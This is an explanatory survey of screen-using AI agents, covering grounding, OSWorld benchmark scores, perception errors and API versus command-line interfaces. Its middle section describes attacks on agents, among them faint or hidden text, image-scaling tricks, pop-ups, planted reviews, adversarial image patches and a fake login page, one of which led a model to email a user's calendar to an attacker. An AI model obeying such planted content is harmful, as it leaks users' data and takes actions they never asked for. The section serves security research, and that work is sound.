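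In 2024, working from screen pixels alone was too difficult for models. By August 2026, agents that observed only the screen ranked near the top of the best-known test of everyday computer use.

### One click, step by step

Suppose an agent has to tick a box labelled "Send me a copy". The box is 18 by 18 pixels and centred at (900, 600) on a 1920 by 1080 screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives this screen size as the default in OSWorld 2.0, a desktop benchmark. Harnesses often shrink a screenshot before passing it to the model, because larger images cost more to process. This example uses an invented size of 1280 by 720 for the shrunken screenshot.

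1. The harness captures 2,073,600 pixels and shrinks them to 921,600, or 44% of the original number. The box is now 12 pixels wide, with its centre at (600, 400). Letters that were 9 pixels high are now 6 pixels high.
2. The model reads the labels, matches the right one to the box beside it and outputs a point, say (604, 401).
3. The harness multiplies both numbers by 1.5 to get (906, 601.5). This is 6 pixels to the right of the centre, and the edge is 9 pixels away, so the click lands. A harness that forgot this step would click more than 350 pixels from the box.
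4. The operating system delivers the click to whatever is at that point by then. After a pause, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the box has a tick.

Shrinking the picture blurs small letters, and it can also spoil the model's aim. Assume that the model's error in each direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, whatever the size of the image it receives. For a box w pixels wide in that image, the chance of a hit is

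P(hit) = P(|error| < w/2)²

In the shrunken image, the edge is 6 pixels from the centre, or two standard deviations, and the model hits the box about 91% of the time. In the full image, the edge is three standard deviations away, and the model hits the box 99.5% of the time. The chance of 20 hits in a row is about 16% with the shrunken image and 90% with the full one. A real agent does better if it notices a miss and clicks again.

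The fourth step can fail even when the agent aims correctly. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a hotel-booking task in which a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent finds the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. An agent that names an element usually avoids this failure, because the browser looks up the element's position at the moment of the click.

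### What the screen doesn't show

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) divides the state of a desktop into five parts: what is visible, the hidden state of applications (such as the clipboard or the current selection), saved files, running programs, and the task context. A screenshot directly shows only the first.

Their example is a document that may or may not have unsaved changes. The two states can differ on the screen by a single character in the title bar. If that character becomes illegible in a shrunken screenshot, the agent can't tell the states apart, although only one calls for saving. Saving again is harmless in either state. Pasting is riskier, because the screen usually doesn't show what is on the clipboard.

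Content below the edge of the window is easier to recover, but the agent has to scroll to it and then remember what has scrolled out of view.

### Numbered boxes and separate grounding models

Early agents were especially bad at grounding, or finding the right coordinates. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this reduced success on data-science and engineering tasks that mixed code with graphical software. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 4.2% of the time with screenshots alone and up to 12.6% with the accessibility tree, which included each element's exact position.

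Giving the model both the screenshot and the accessibility tree did not help, and it completed 11.4% of tasks. It seems to have had trouble matching lines in the tree to items in the screenshot. Adding set-of-marks, the numbered frames described earlier, raised the success rate to 15.6%. The program that drew the frames took their positions from the accessibility tree and added the same numbers to the tree.

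An agent that uses this form of set-of-marks therefore relies on more than screenshots. If an application draws its controls on a canvas and exposes nothing to screen readers, the program has no coordinates for drawing the boxes.

The other remedy was to add a separate grounding model. The main model decides what to click and describes it in words, and the grounding model, trained only to find things on screens, turns the description into coordinates. In results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of tasks on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified by itself, and 51.0% in a system that paired it with a small grounding model called Jedi-7B. The system did better with a limit of 15 steps (42.4%) than o3 alone did with 100. The two set-ups may also have differed in other ways, so grounding may not account for the whole gain.

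General models have since learned to locate screen elements on their own. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill, called grounding, with 1,581 instructions, each for one element in a screenshot of professional desktop software. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still misses about one target in 14 on these screens, which were chosen to be difficult.

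### Scores on OSWorld

OSWorld, which appeared in April 2024, gives an agent a Linux desktop and a short request, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. A program then checks the final state of the machine. Pillai and colleagues recount that in the original evaluation, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. A new version, OSWorld-Verified, corrected many of the tasks in July 2025.

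The official OSWorld-Verified results record whether each agent received the accessibility tree and whether it could act by running code. The table gives a selection from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of those results that Yutori, a maker of web agents, published in August. None of the agents in the table used the tree.

| System | Date of result | Could run code | Tasks completed |
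|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | July 2025 | no | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | no | 43.9% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | July 2025 | no | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | no | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | no | 72.1% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | April 2026 | no | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | no | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | no | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | yes | 90.2% |

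In about a year, the best score for a single model working only from the screen rose from 43.9% to 86.0%. The tree has almost disappeared from the upper part of the list. Only one model above 35% used it, a version of AutoGLM from August 2025 that scored 47.3%. Hardly anybody has entered a strong model with the tree, so these results don't show that it is useless to today's models.

Most entries are single runs on about 360 tasks, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. Newer figures exist outside the official list. For example, Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Alibaba's self-reported score of 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max.

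### What an OSWorld score measures

The research organisation Epoch AI argues in a review of the benchmark that the scores are a poor measure of how well an agent uses a screen. One reviewer went through every task, and a second checked a random sample. They found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands in a terminal. In a further 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. For example, an agent asked to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet can write a few lines of Python and make little use of the spreadsheet program.

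An agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal window and run code, even where the table's code column lists "no". Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets during a task, although its harness offered no tool for running code.

Faults in the tasks also matter. About 10% have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a check that is too strict. Another check is too lax and accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, even to an unusable 10%. About 10% of tasks rely on live websites that may change, and many instructions are ambiguous. Epoch AI also objects that the makers keep revising the instructions, so scores from different dates are hard to compare.

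Terminal use alone is unlikely to explain Claude Fable 5's 86%. If the model passed all of the 45% of tasks where code can replace some or all of the clicking, it must still have passed (86 − 45) / 55, or about 75%, of the others. This assumes that Epoch AI's shares still hold for the current tasks, but it leaves little doubt that the model can operate ordinary software from pictures. Because some tasks are faulty, the last few points below 100% are weak evidence about perception.

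### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. It replaces live websites with 31 self-hosted ones. Two people complete each task to check that it is solvable, and its developers run strong agents on it to find loopholes in the scoring. All the models in the first evaluation, published in June 2026, observed screenshots.

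Agents that scored between 79% and 83% on the old benchmark did far worse on the new one. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, the average credit for the checkpoints within each task, was 54.8%.

Later models do better, though their developers test them under different conditions. Steel.dev lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as completing 32.0% of tasks. It lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access.

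*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes most of the agents' failures to causes other than vision. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. But perception and timing mattered on some tasks that people find quick. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents. The paper's reasons include the moving pop-up and the difficulty of checking an edited video from a few still images.

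Taking a fresh screenshot after every action also uses up steps. With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% after 150 steps and 49.1% after 500, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Letting Claude Opus 4.8 send several actions at once cut its average from about 190 steps to 103. It also completed slightly more tasks (20.6%, up from 18.5%), so taking fewer screenshots did not obviously hurt its performance.

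The new benchmark addresses only part of Epoch AI's criticism. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, program interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these and the screen. The agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the two models' 216 runs, and in about 14% it extracted hidden state from an application, for instance by querying the browser for a page's internal data.

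A designer who gives an agent only screenshots doesn't fully control what it observes. If the agent can open a terminal or the browser's developer tools, it can display the page source on its own screen. The source can supply information missing from the rendered page, but it also exposes the agent to hidden text that the screenshots had kept out.

### Telling what changed

Completing a task doesn't prove that an agent understood each screen. Pillai and colleagues tested screen understanding more directly, using recordings of people doing office work on Linux desktops. They gave eight vision-language models two kinds of problem, and human reviewers kept only those with one defensible answer.

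In the first kind, the model received three shuffled screenshots and had to restore their original order. In 105 of the 463 cases, one screenshot was a decoy from a different recording, and the model also had to pick it out without knowing there was one. Guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 65.1% correct without a decoy and 65.7% with one. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 97.1% of the decoys but got the complete answer right in only 51.4% of those cases, because it often put the other two screenshots in the wrong order.

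In the second kind of task, the model compared 1,550 pairs of screen images, each showing the screen just before and just after a single action, and had to name the action. The best F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. For keyboard commands, the best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases.

A working agent has an easier job, because it usually knows what it just did and the order of its screenshots. But it still has to judge whether the action had the intended effect. If an agent can't recognise a drag from its result, it may also fail to notice that a drag it attempted did nothing.

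High scores on OSWorld don't guarantee this ability. Holo 3.1, a close relative of the Holo3 model that scored 80.4% in the table above, scored lowest at identifying decoys, at 12.4%. More reasoning made little difference to how well any model ordered the screenshots.

### Easy pictures that models still misread

Some of the remaining errors are more basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find simple. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

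The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

That last figure is a share of errors, not of all answers. If it held for a model that was right 97% of the time, about 2% of that model's answers would be visual mistakes. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so it overstates how often models misread ordinary pictures. Still, models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

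A small error rate matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may look at a hundred screens in one task and act on each. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. An agent that misreads a small icon will probably gain more from an enlarged view of it than from thinking longer about the same image.

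## Deceiving an agent that sees only the screen

A screenshot agent seems safe from the hidden text that can deceive an agent reading page source. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The browser doesn't draw hidden text, such as code comments, undisplayed blocks and labels for screen readers.
2. The agent reads only what the browser draws.
3. If a person can't see something on the screen, the model can't read it in the screenshot.

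It would follow that the agent never reads anything hidden from the user.

The first two premises have a few exceptions, such as page addresses passed to the agent as text, but are accurate enough to accept here. The third premise has to cover everything that the browser draws but a person misses, such as white text on an off-white background. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it is false.

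A screenshot is a grid of numbers. The model receives those numbers from a file, often after the harness has resized the image, while a person sees them only after a display has turned them into light. Text can be lost on the display but remain in the file, so the model can sometimes read text that a person can't see.

### Text too faint to notice

If an app draws black letters on a white background at 3% opacity, each colour value in the letters drops from 255 to about 247. Most people would see a blank area, but the words are still present in the screenshot's pixel values.

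Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, drew a harmless sentence over phone screens at five opacities from 2% to 20% and tested whether six models could read it. The paper puts the limit of human detection at roughly 5% opacity. The models read the sentence in 596 of 600 trials, with 20 trials per model at each opacity, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V never missed it. An attacker needs an app on the victim's phone with permission to draw over other apps, but doesn't need to know which model the agent uses.

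This experiment measured only whether agents could read faint text. Li, Geng and colleagues tested whether such text also changes what an agent does in *When Agents See Differently* (2026). They altered 13 open-source Android apps, as a malicious publisher could before release. For agents that use screenshots, they added a decoy button and misleading text that differed from its background by 12 levels out of 255. These additions stayed the same whatever the user asked for. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

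Only one of the five agents, AppAgent, worked from screenshots alone. Depending on the type of task, it clicked the decoy in 58.9% to 80.8% of tasks with GPT-4o and in 56.2% to 84.2% with Qwen3.5-Flash. The paper's overall average of 67.2% also includes agents that read text. The attacker here must control the app's code and know roughly what people use it for.

Li and colleagues also showed a screenshot of an altered app to 186 people, none of whom mentioned the faint text. After learning where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could make it out only by zooming in or raising the brightness. The remaining 41% or so could apparently read it once they knew where it was, but that makes little difference to a user who is glancing at a phone while an agent works. Another nine people used an altered app themselves and didn't notice the text either.

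On the web, the attacker may need to control only some of a page's content. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant answers questions about screenshots the user takes. They hid instructions in an image as pale blue text on yellow. Comet passed the text to its model without separating it from the user's question, and the model could then act on it with the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether the model read the pixels itself or a separate text-recognition program did. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their report shows that the attack worked on a commercial product but gives no success rate.

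### Pixels that the display doesn't show

Many phones have rounded corners and a hole in the screen for the camera. The operating system still draws a full rectangle, and a screenshot records all of it, including the areas the user can't see because the phone has no display there.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues put a short command in the corners of two phones' screens, and all five agents they tested read it. Li and colleagues put their decoy button under the camera, which partly covered it. These areas hold only a few words. They also vary between phones, so the attacker's app has to look up the shape of the screen. A harness could blank them out, and the agent should lose little information because app designers already avoid putting anything important there.

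The phone study also found an exception to the second premise. Four of the five agents saved each screenshot as a file on the phone before sending it to the computer that ran the agent. In 19 or 20 of 20 trials with each of these agents, a malicious app with access to the phone's storage altered the file before it was sent, so the agent read something the screen had never displayed. The fifth agent, MobA, avoided the attack because it sent the image directly to the computer.

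### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Li and colleagues suggest shrinking or blurring screenshots to remove faint text, though this can also make the agent worse at its ordinary work. But shrinking an image can also make hidden text visible.

A program that shrinks an image computes each new pixel from several old ones, and it may give some of them much more weight than others. An attacker who knows the weights can arrange the image so that a message is lost among the surrounding pixels in the full-size version the user sees but stands out in the smaller copy the model receives.

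Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the agent service Genspark. In one case, a user gave an ordinary-looking image to Gemini's command-line tool, and text hidden in the image led the model to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking.

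The attacker has to control the image and know how the product resizes it. Trail of Bits used test images to work out how each product does this. The firm gives no success rates, and its demonstrations used images that the user supplied directly. An attack through an image on a web page may be harder, because the browser can resize the image before the harness resizes the screenshot. The firm recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the exact image that the model receives.

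### Pop-ups in plain view

The argument that screen-only agents are safer applies only to deceptions that people can't see. An attacker can also put a deception in plain view and count on the user not to be watching.

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran the best-known early test, in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. They added pop-ups to 50 easy OSWorld tasks and tested screenshot agents built on five models of the time. The agents clicked the pop-up in 80% to 100% of the steps where one appeared, though a click had no further consequences. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups reduced the click rate by at most a quarter.

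In the main test, the attacker knew the user's task and the pop-up's exact position. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results when the pop-up changed.

| Content of the pop-up | Steps in which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the user's task, with the pop-up's coordinates | 93.3% |
| Fake virus warning instead of the task | 90.0% |
| Button labelled as an advertisement | 66.5% |
| Guess at the task, based on the screen | 53.9% |
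| Summary of the task, without coordinates | 11.3% |

The last figure probably reflects how badly agents aimed their clicks in 2024. Without coordinates, the agent had to find the pop-up itself, and it usually couldn't. Current models are far better at locating things on a screen, so poor aim is unlikely to protect them.

Most attacks also require further steps after the click. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retests pop-ups on agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. It counts attempted and completed attacks separately and finds that a high attempt rate can come with a much lower completion rate.

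Some visible deceptions would fool a watching user too. In one attack in the phone study, a malicious app waited for the user's agent to open the messaging app WeChat and then covered it with a copy of the login page. All five agents typed the user's password into the copy in every one of 20 trials. The malicious app needed the broad permissions that Android grants to accessibility software.

### Posts, reviews and listings

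An attacker often doesn't need to draw anything over the screen, because websites and apps exist partly to display what other people write. A shop shows reviews and a social network shows comments. Anyone with an account can put words there, and the platform itself draws them, in its own typeface, for every visitor. The attacker needs no access to the page's code, and the text reaches a screenshot agent because it is ordinary visible content. (A printed sign can reach a robot's camera in much the same way.)

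It is also hard for the agent to tell from a screenshot who wrote what. Page source often marks a block as a review or a comment, but in a screenshot the agent has to infer this from the layout. On a shopping site, a stranger's text can look much like the shop's own.

In *MIRAGE*, one of two unrelated 2026 papers with that name, Guo, Liu and colleagues started with 96 screenshots from ten popular phone apps. They used AI models to write misleading reviews, comments, messages and profile text, and to draw them into the screenshots in each app's own style. This produced 1,111 test images covering 11 attack goals, such as making the agent tap the wrong item, wait or end its task. The attacker had to know the kind of task a user might have, but didn't need to know anything about the model.

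The five models tested took the attacker's intended action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The rate averaged 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok, probably because reviews and posts take up more of the screen in some apps than in others. The attacker's goal mattered even more. Attempts to make an agent wait or follow a link worked up to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 26% for attempts to redirect it within the same screen.

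Each test covered a single action on an edited screenshot, with no matching run on the original. Some of the "successes" may therefore be mistakes the model would have made anyway. None of the five models was among the leading ones in late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would perform.

How realistic an image looked had almost no correlation with whether the attack worked (−0.03), so rejecting odd-looking screenshots would not single out the dangerous ones. Deleting all text written by strangers isn't an option either, because an agent that compares products has to read reviews.

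### Pictures that contain no words

A picture can also steer a model without containing any text for a filter to catch. If attackers have a copy of the model, they can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen action. They then adjust the pixels over thousands of rounds until the model takes that action. To a person, the result looks like faint noise or a slightly altered photograph.

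In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) altered the colours of whole web pages to try to make an agent click a chosen point. They changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. Across 712 real and computer-generated pages, the attack, which they later renamed WebInject, succeeded 96.3% to 97.5% of the time on five open models. Pop-ups with written instructions succeeded 2.5% to 34.5% of the time on the same pages.

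The attacker must control the page's code, have the model's internal parameters, and predict the user's request and type of monitor. The predicted request does not have to match exactly, since the attack worked nearly as well with a reworded request in a test on one model. The monitor's colour settings alter the screenshot, and noise that ignored those settings never worked.

The second *MIRAGE* paper (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change much less of the page, only an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement or a seller's picture. That is about a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The team tested the attack on 163 recorded web tasks with SeeAct, the agent from the hidden-field tests, which describes an action before finding its element in the page source. The table gives success rates as percentages. The WebInject column comes from the team's own simplified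 version of that attack, which may explain some of its lower scores.

| Model | WebInject, description | MIRAGE, description | MIRAGE, description and element |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 79.1 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.4 | 95.0 | 70.2 |
| Phi-4 | 81.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 59.5 | 97.1 | 95.6 |

With Llama 3.2, the second step stopped about a quarter of the attacks that had passed the first. With Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, the unaltered page source made almost no difference.

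In a separate test of visibility, 30 people compared pairs of screenshots, one altered by MIRAGE and one by another attack, and picked the one that seemed malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. This shows that MIRAGE's patch looks less suspicious than a pop-up or full-page noise, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the patch on its own.

Dai and colleagues took about an hour to compute each patch, using the model's parameters, the rest of the screenshot and the user's request. A real advertiser would rarely know the last two. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, removed much of this requirement by altering a single product or profile picture so that it would work for many requests and page layouts. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's listing.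 Their agents received a list of page elements as well as a screenshot.

Han and colleagues used 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen a different listing when the picture was unaltered. With the altered picture, it switched to the attacker's listing in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. SeeAct usually went on to complete the purchase or booking. Han and colleagues had used the same page arrangements when preparing the pictures, so these figures may be too high for new arrangements. The attack worked less well on home-service sites, where the pictures are often smaller.

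All three attacks require the parameters of an open model. Wang and colleagues didn't test closed models, and Dai and colleagues list them as a limitation. Keeping a model's parameters secret may not fully protect it, however, because Han and colleagues report that their pictures also affected models that weren't used to make them. They also tried defences designed against their attack, but these helped only when they made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks.

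### Which part of the argument survives

*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes protecting agents from planted instructions by turning all the text their tools return into images. On 164 customer-service tasks, this lowered the success rates of three models by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. On 100 programming tasks, which often depend on exact characters, one model lost nothing and the other two lost 9 and 10 points. But models can also read and follow instructions in images, so converting the text can't be the whole defence.

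The first two premises still hold for text that the browser never draws, so that text can't reach a screenshot agent. The third fails for text that the browser draws faintly. On the bin-collection page, at most one note, the white text, can reach a screenshot agent without the user noticing, compared with five for an agent that reads the page source.

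## Structured APIs: success without a screen, and what can still deceive

An agent asked to book a meeting could open an online calendar, find the right day and fill in a form. With access to the calendar's API, it could instead create the event in a single call, as *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) illustrates. It would not have to find a button or risk misreading small text, but it could do only what the calendar's developers had chosen to expose.

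Suppose the council in the bin-collection example offered such an interface. The agent would first receive a description of a function:

```json
{"name": "next_collection",
 "description": "Returns the next bin collection for a postcode.",
 "parameters": {"postcode": "text"}}
```

After calling the function, it would receive a record:

```json
{"date": "2026-09-14", "subscription": 52.00,
 "currency": "GBP", "notice": "Put bins out by 7 a.m."}
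```

The date and price are exact, and the agent doesn't have to work out from the layout which number is which. But if no function accepts reports of missed collections, the agent can't report one, even if the council's website has a form for it.

Agents can bypass the screen in three main ways. A tool server, such as one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), publishes a list of operations like the one above. On a command line, the agent types commands and reads the text that programs print. The agent can also read program state directly, for instance by opening the database where a calendar app keeps its events. *StateAct*, a harness built around direct reads, is meant to avoid a form of aliasing in which different states of a program produce the same pixels.

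### Screen, tools or both

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop applications. The agent worked with screenshots and a mouse, with the applications' MCP tools, or with both, and had five minutes per attempt. The checks for task completion monitored the applications' internal state, so they didn't depend on what appeared on the screen. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

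| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen | Tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4 | 63.0 | 90.4 |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3 | 51.8 | 74.7 |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| All | 201 | 70.65 | 53.23 | 75.12 |

The agent in the screen condition could also run shell commands, so its 70.65% score didn't come from screenshots alone. Giving the agent both inputs added only nine tasks overall, seven of them among the longest. A long task gives a screen agent more chances to misclick or run out of time, and one tool call can replace many clicks.

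When the agent had only tools, missing functions caused 48% of its failures. If it had solved those tasks, it would have completed about 76% of tasks, roughly the same as with both inputs.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, added 158 tools to the OSWorld desktop benchmark and let agents choose between a tool call and a screen action at every step. These are the success rates with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs:

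| Agent | Screen | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% |

Agent-S2.5 also runs on o3, but a separate grounding model finds the screen coordinates. The tools added 12.4 points for o3 alone and only 2.4 for Agent-S2.5, which suggests that the tools mostly made up for o3's trouble finding the right coordinates. Current models find them far more accurately, so they may gain less from tools on tasks like these.

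The tools also suited the test unusually well. The team made some of them by having o3 write code for every OSWorld task and turning the working solutions into tools. Reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task, but an ordinary tool server would probably still cover less of what the benchmark requires.

The "tool invocation rate" reported by Jia and colleagues counts only tasks that the agent completed, so it can't exceed the success rate. They argue that models use tools too little because the highest rate was 36.3%. But Claude Sonnet 4, which had that rate, completed 43.3% of tasks, so it made the right choice about whether to use tools in about 84% of its successes. Counting only completed tasks also helps explain why agents with higher rates were more successful.

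### The same desktop tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of agent the same instructions, starting state and final check for 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Screen agents could use only a mouse and keyboard. Command-line agents could inspect files freely but had to make changes through "skills", sets of commands written for each application.

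The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. This comparison understates the screen's advantage because the command-line agent had the newer model. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% with the command line. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% with the screen and 24.3% with the command line.

Much of the gap comes from the skills. Each final check consisted of several checkpoints, such as whether a file contained a certain label, and the original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of them. The team then had GPT-5.5 repair the skills until every checkpoint was achievable. The table shows the pass rates, in percent, for some kinds of task.

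| Kind of task | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original skills, GPT-5.5 | Repaired skills, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game development | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

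Zhou and colleagues treat the 69.3% as a diagnostic upper bound because the repairs used the programs that check the answers. A developer who had never seen the test might not have added the same functions. But even when the skills could satisfy every checkpoint, the agent failed almost a third of the tasks, so missing functions weren't its only problem.

One task asked for a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages and labelled shapes. Every command-line agent completed it by creating the pages and shapes directly, while every screen agent failed, typically because it ran out of steps partway through. The reverse happened on a task to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. The audio editor has a menu for this, but the original skills couldn't reliably create the labels.

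Command-line agents also lacked information that a screen user gets automatically. When a person adds an object through a menu, the application gives it a default name. An agent that creates the object by command may have to supply the name itself and can guess wrong.

On 176 tasks, giving the GPT-5.4 screen agent the exact menu steps raised its pass rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it cut the average time by a fifth. The agent still had to find each control and keep track of its progress.

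### Reading a phone without its screen

In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on Android phones through a developer command line. The agents received only printed text, with no screenshots or accessibility trees. The best, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a standard phone benchmark, and 51.9% on the harder MobileWorld. The best of the three screen agents the team ran, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

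The models differ here as well as the interfaces, since Opus 4.7 is a leading general model and GUI-Owl is a much smaller specialist. *StateAct* kept the model the same, Claude Opus 4.8, and raised success from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld and from 51.3% to 70.1% on MobileWorld. But *StateAct* also checks finished work and passes parts of the task to fresh helper agents, so direct reads may not account for the whole gain.

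To find the limit of the command line, Gu and colleagues worked out command sequences by hand, with help from a language model. They found solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 from MobileWorld. Most of the unsolved tasks involved photographs, drawing or recording. A few depended on values that appeared only on the app's screen, such as the total in a shopping cart.

The phone's screen omits information too. The team wrote 45 kinds of request that are awkward to do by tapping, such as listing every app with permission to use the phone's location. Command-line agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of them, and screen agents 22.2% to 33.3%. The team chose these requests because they favour commands, so the gap doesn't show which interface is better for a typical user. But people do make such requests, and benchmarks built around the screen tend to leave them out.

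Access to the screen still helps agents with desktop tasks. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents completed 54.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with GPT-5.5 and 49.9% with Claude Opus 4.7, while the same models scored about 78% as screen agents. An audit raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%, but the table gives no audited scores for the screen agents, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain.

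*StateAct* has a separate helper for screen work, which its main agent used in only 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. With Opus 4.8, the full system had a partial score of 61.6%, compared with 54.8% for the same model using screenshots alone. Without the helper, the score fell to 45.9%, so an agent may depend on access to the screen even if it seldom uses it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave their agents very different sets of functions. Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, directly tested how the available functions affect task completion on ten locally installed systems. Agents restricted to structured interfaces completed 56 of the 58 tasks for which the necessary function existed, and none of the tasks for which it didn't. With poorer documentation, they completed 50 of the 58, so agents also need to be able to tell what each function does.

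But long lists of tool descriptions can lower an agent's success rate. OSWorld-MCP normally showed agents only the tools relevant to the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 158 descriptions, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. With the usual descriptions in random order, the rate was 22.7% rather than 20.5%, so order may matter too, though a difference of two points could be chance.

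*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in coverage by offering the same operations either as MCP tools or as commands generated from those tools, on 50 long office tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did better with commands when it had to search tens of thousands of records (17.7% against 8.5%), but better with MCP on lighter tasks (11.8% against 7.3%).

Newer models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, performed about equally well with either interface. The published costs imply that they succeeded in only about 14% to 17% of runs, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the interfaces. When agents had both interfaces, they hardly used the commands, so offering a second interface doesn't guarantee that it will help the agent.

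Whether MCP or commands cost less depended on the harness. Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, which saves large tool results to files, and cost less with MCP. GPT-5.5 cost less with commands; its harness repeatedly sent large results back to the model.

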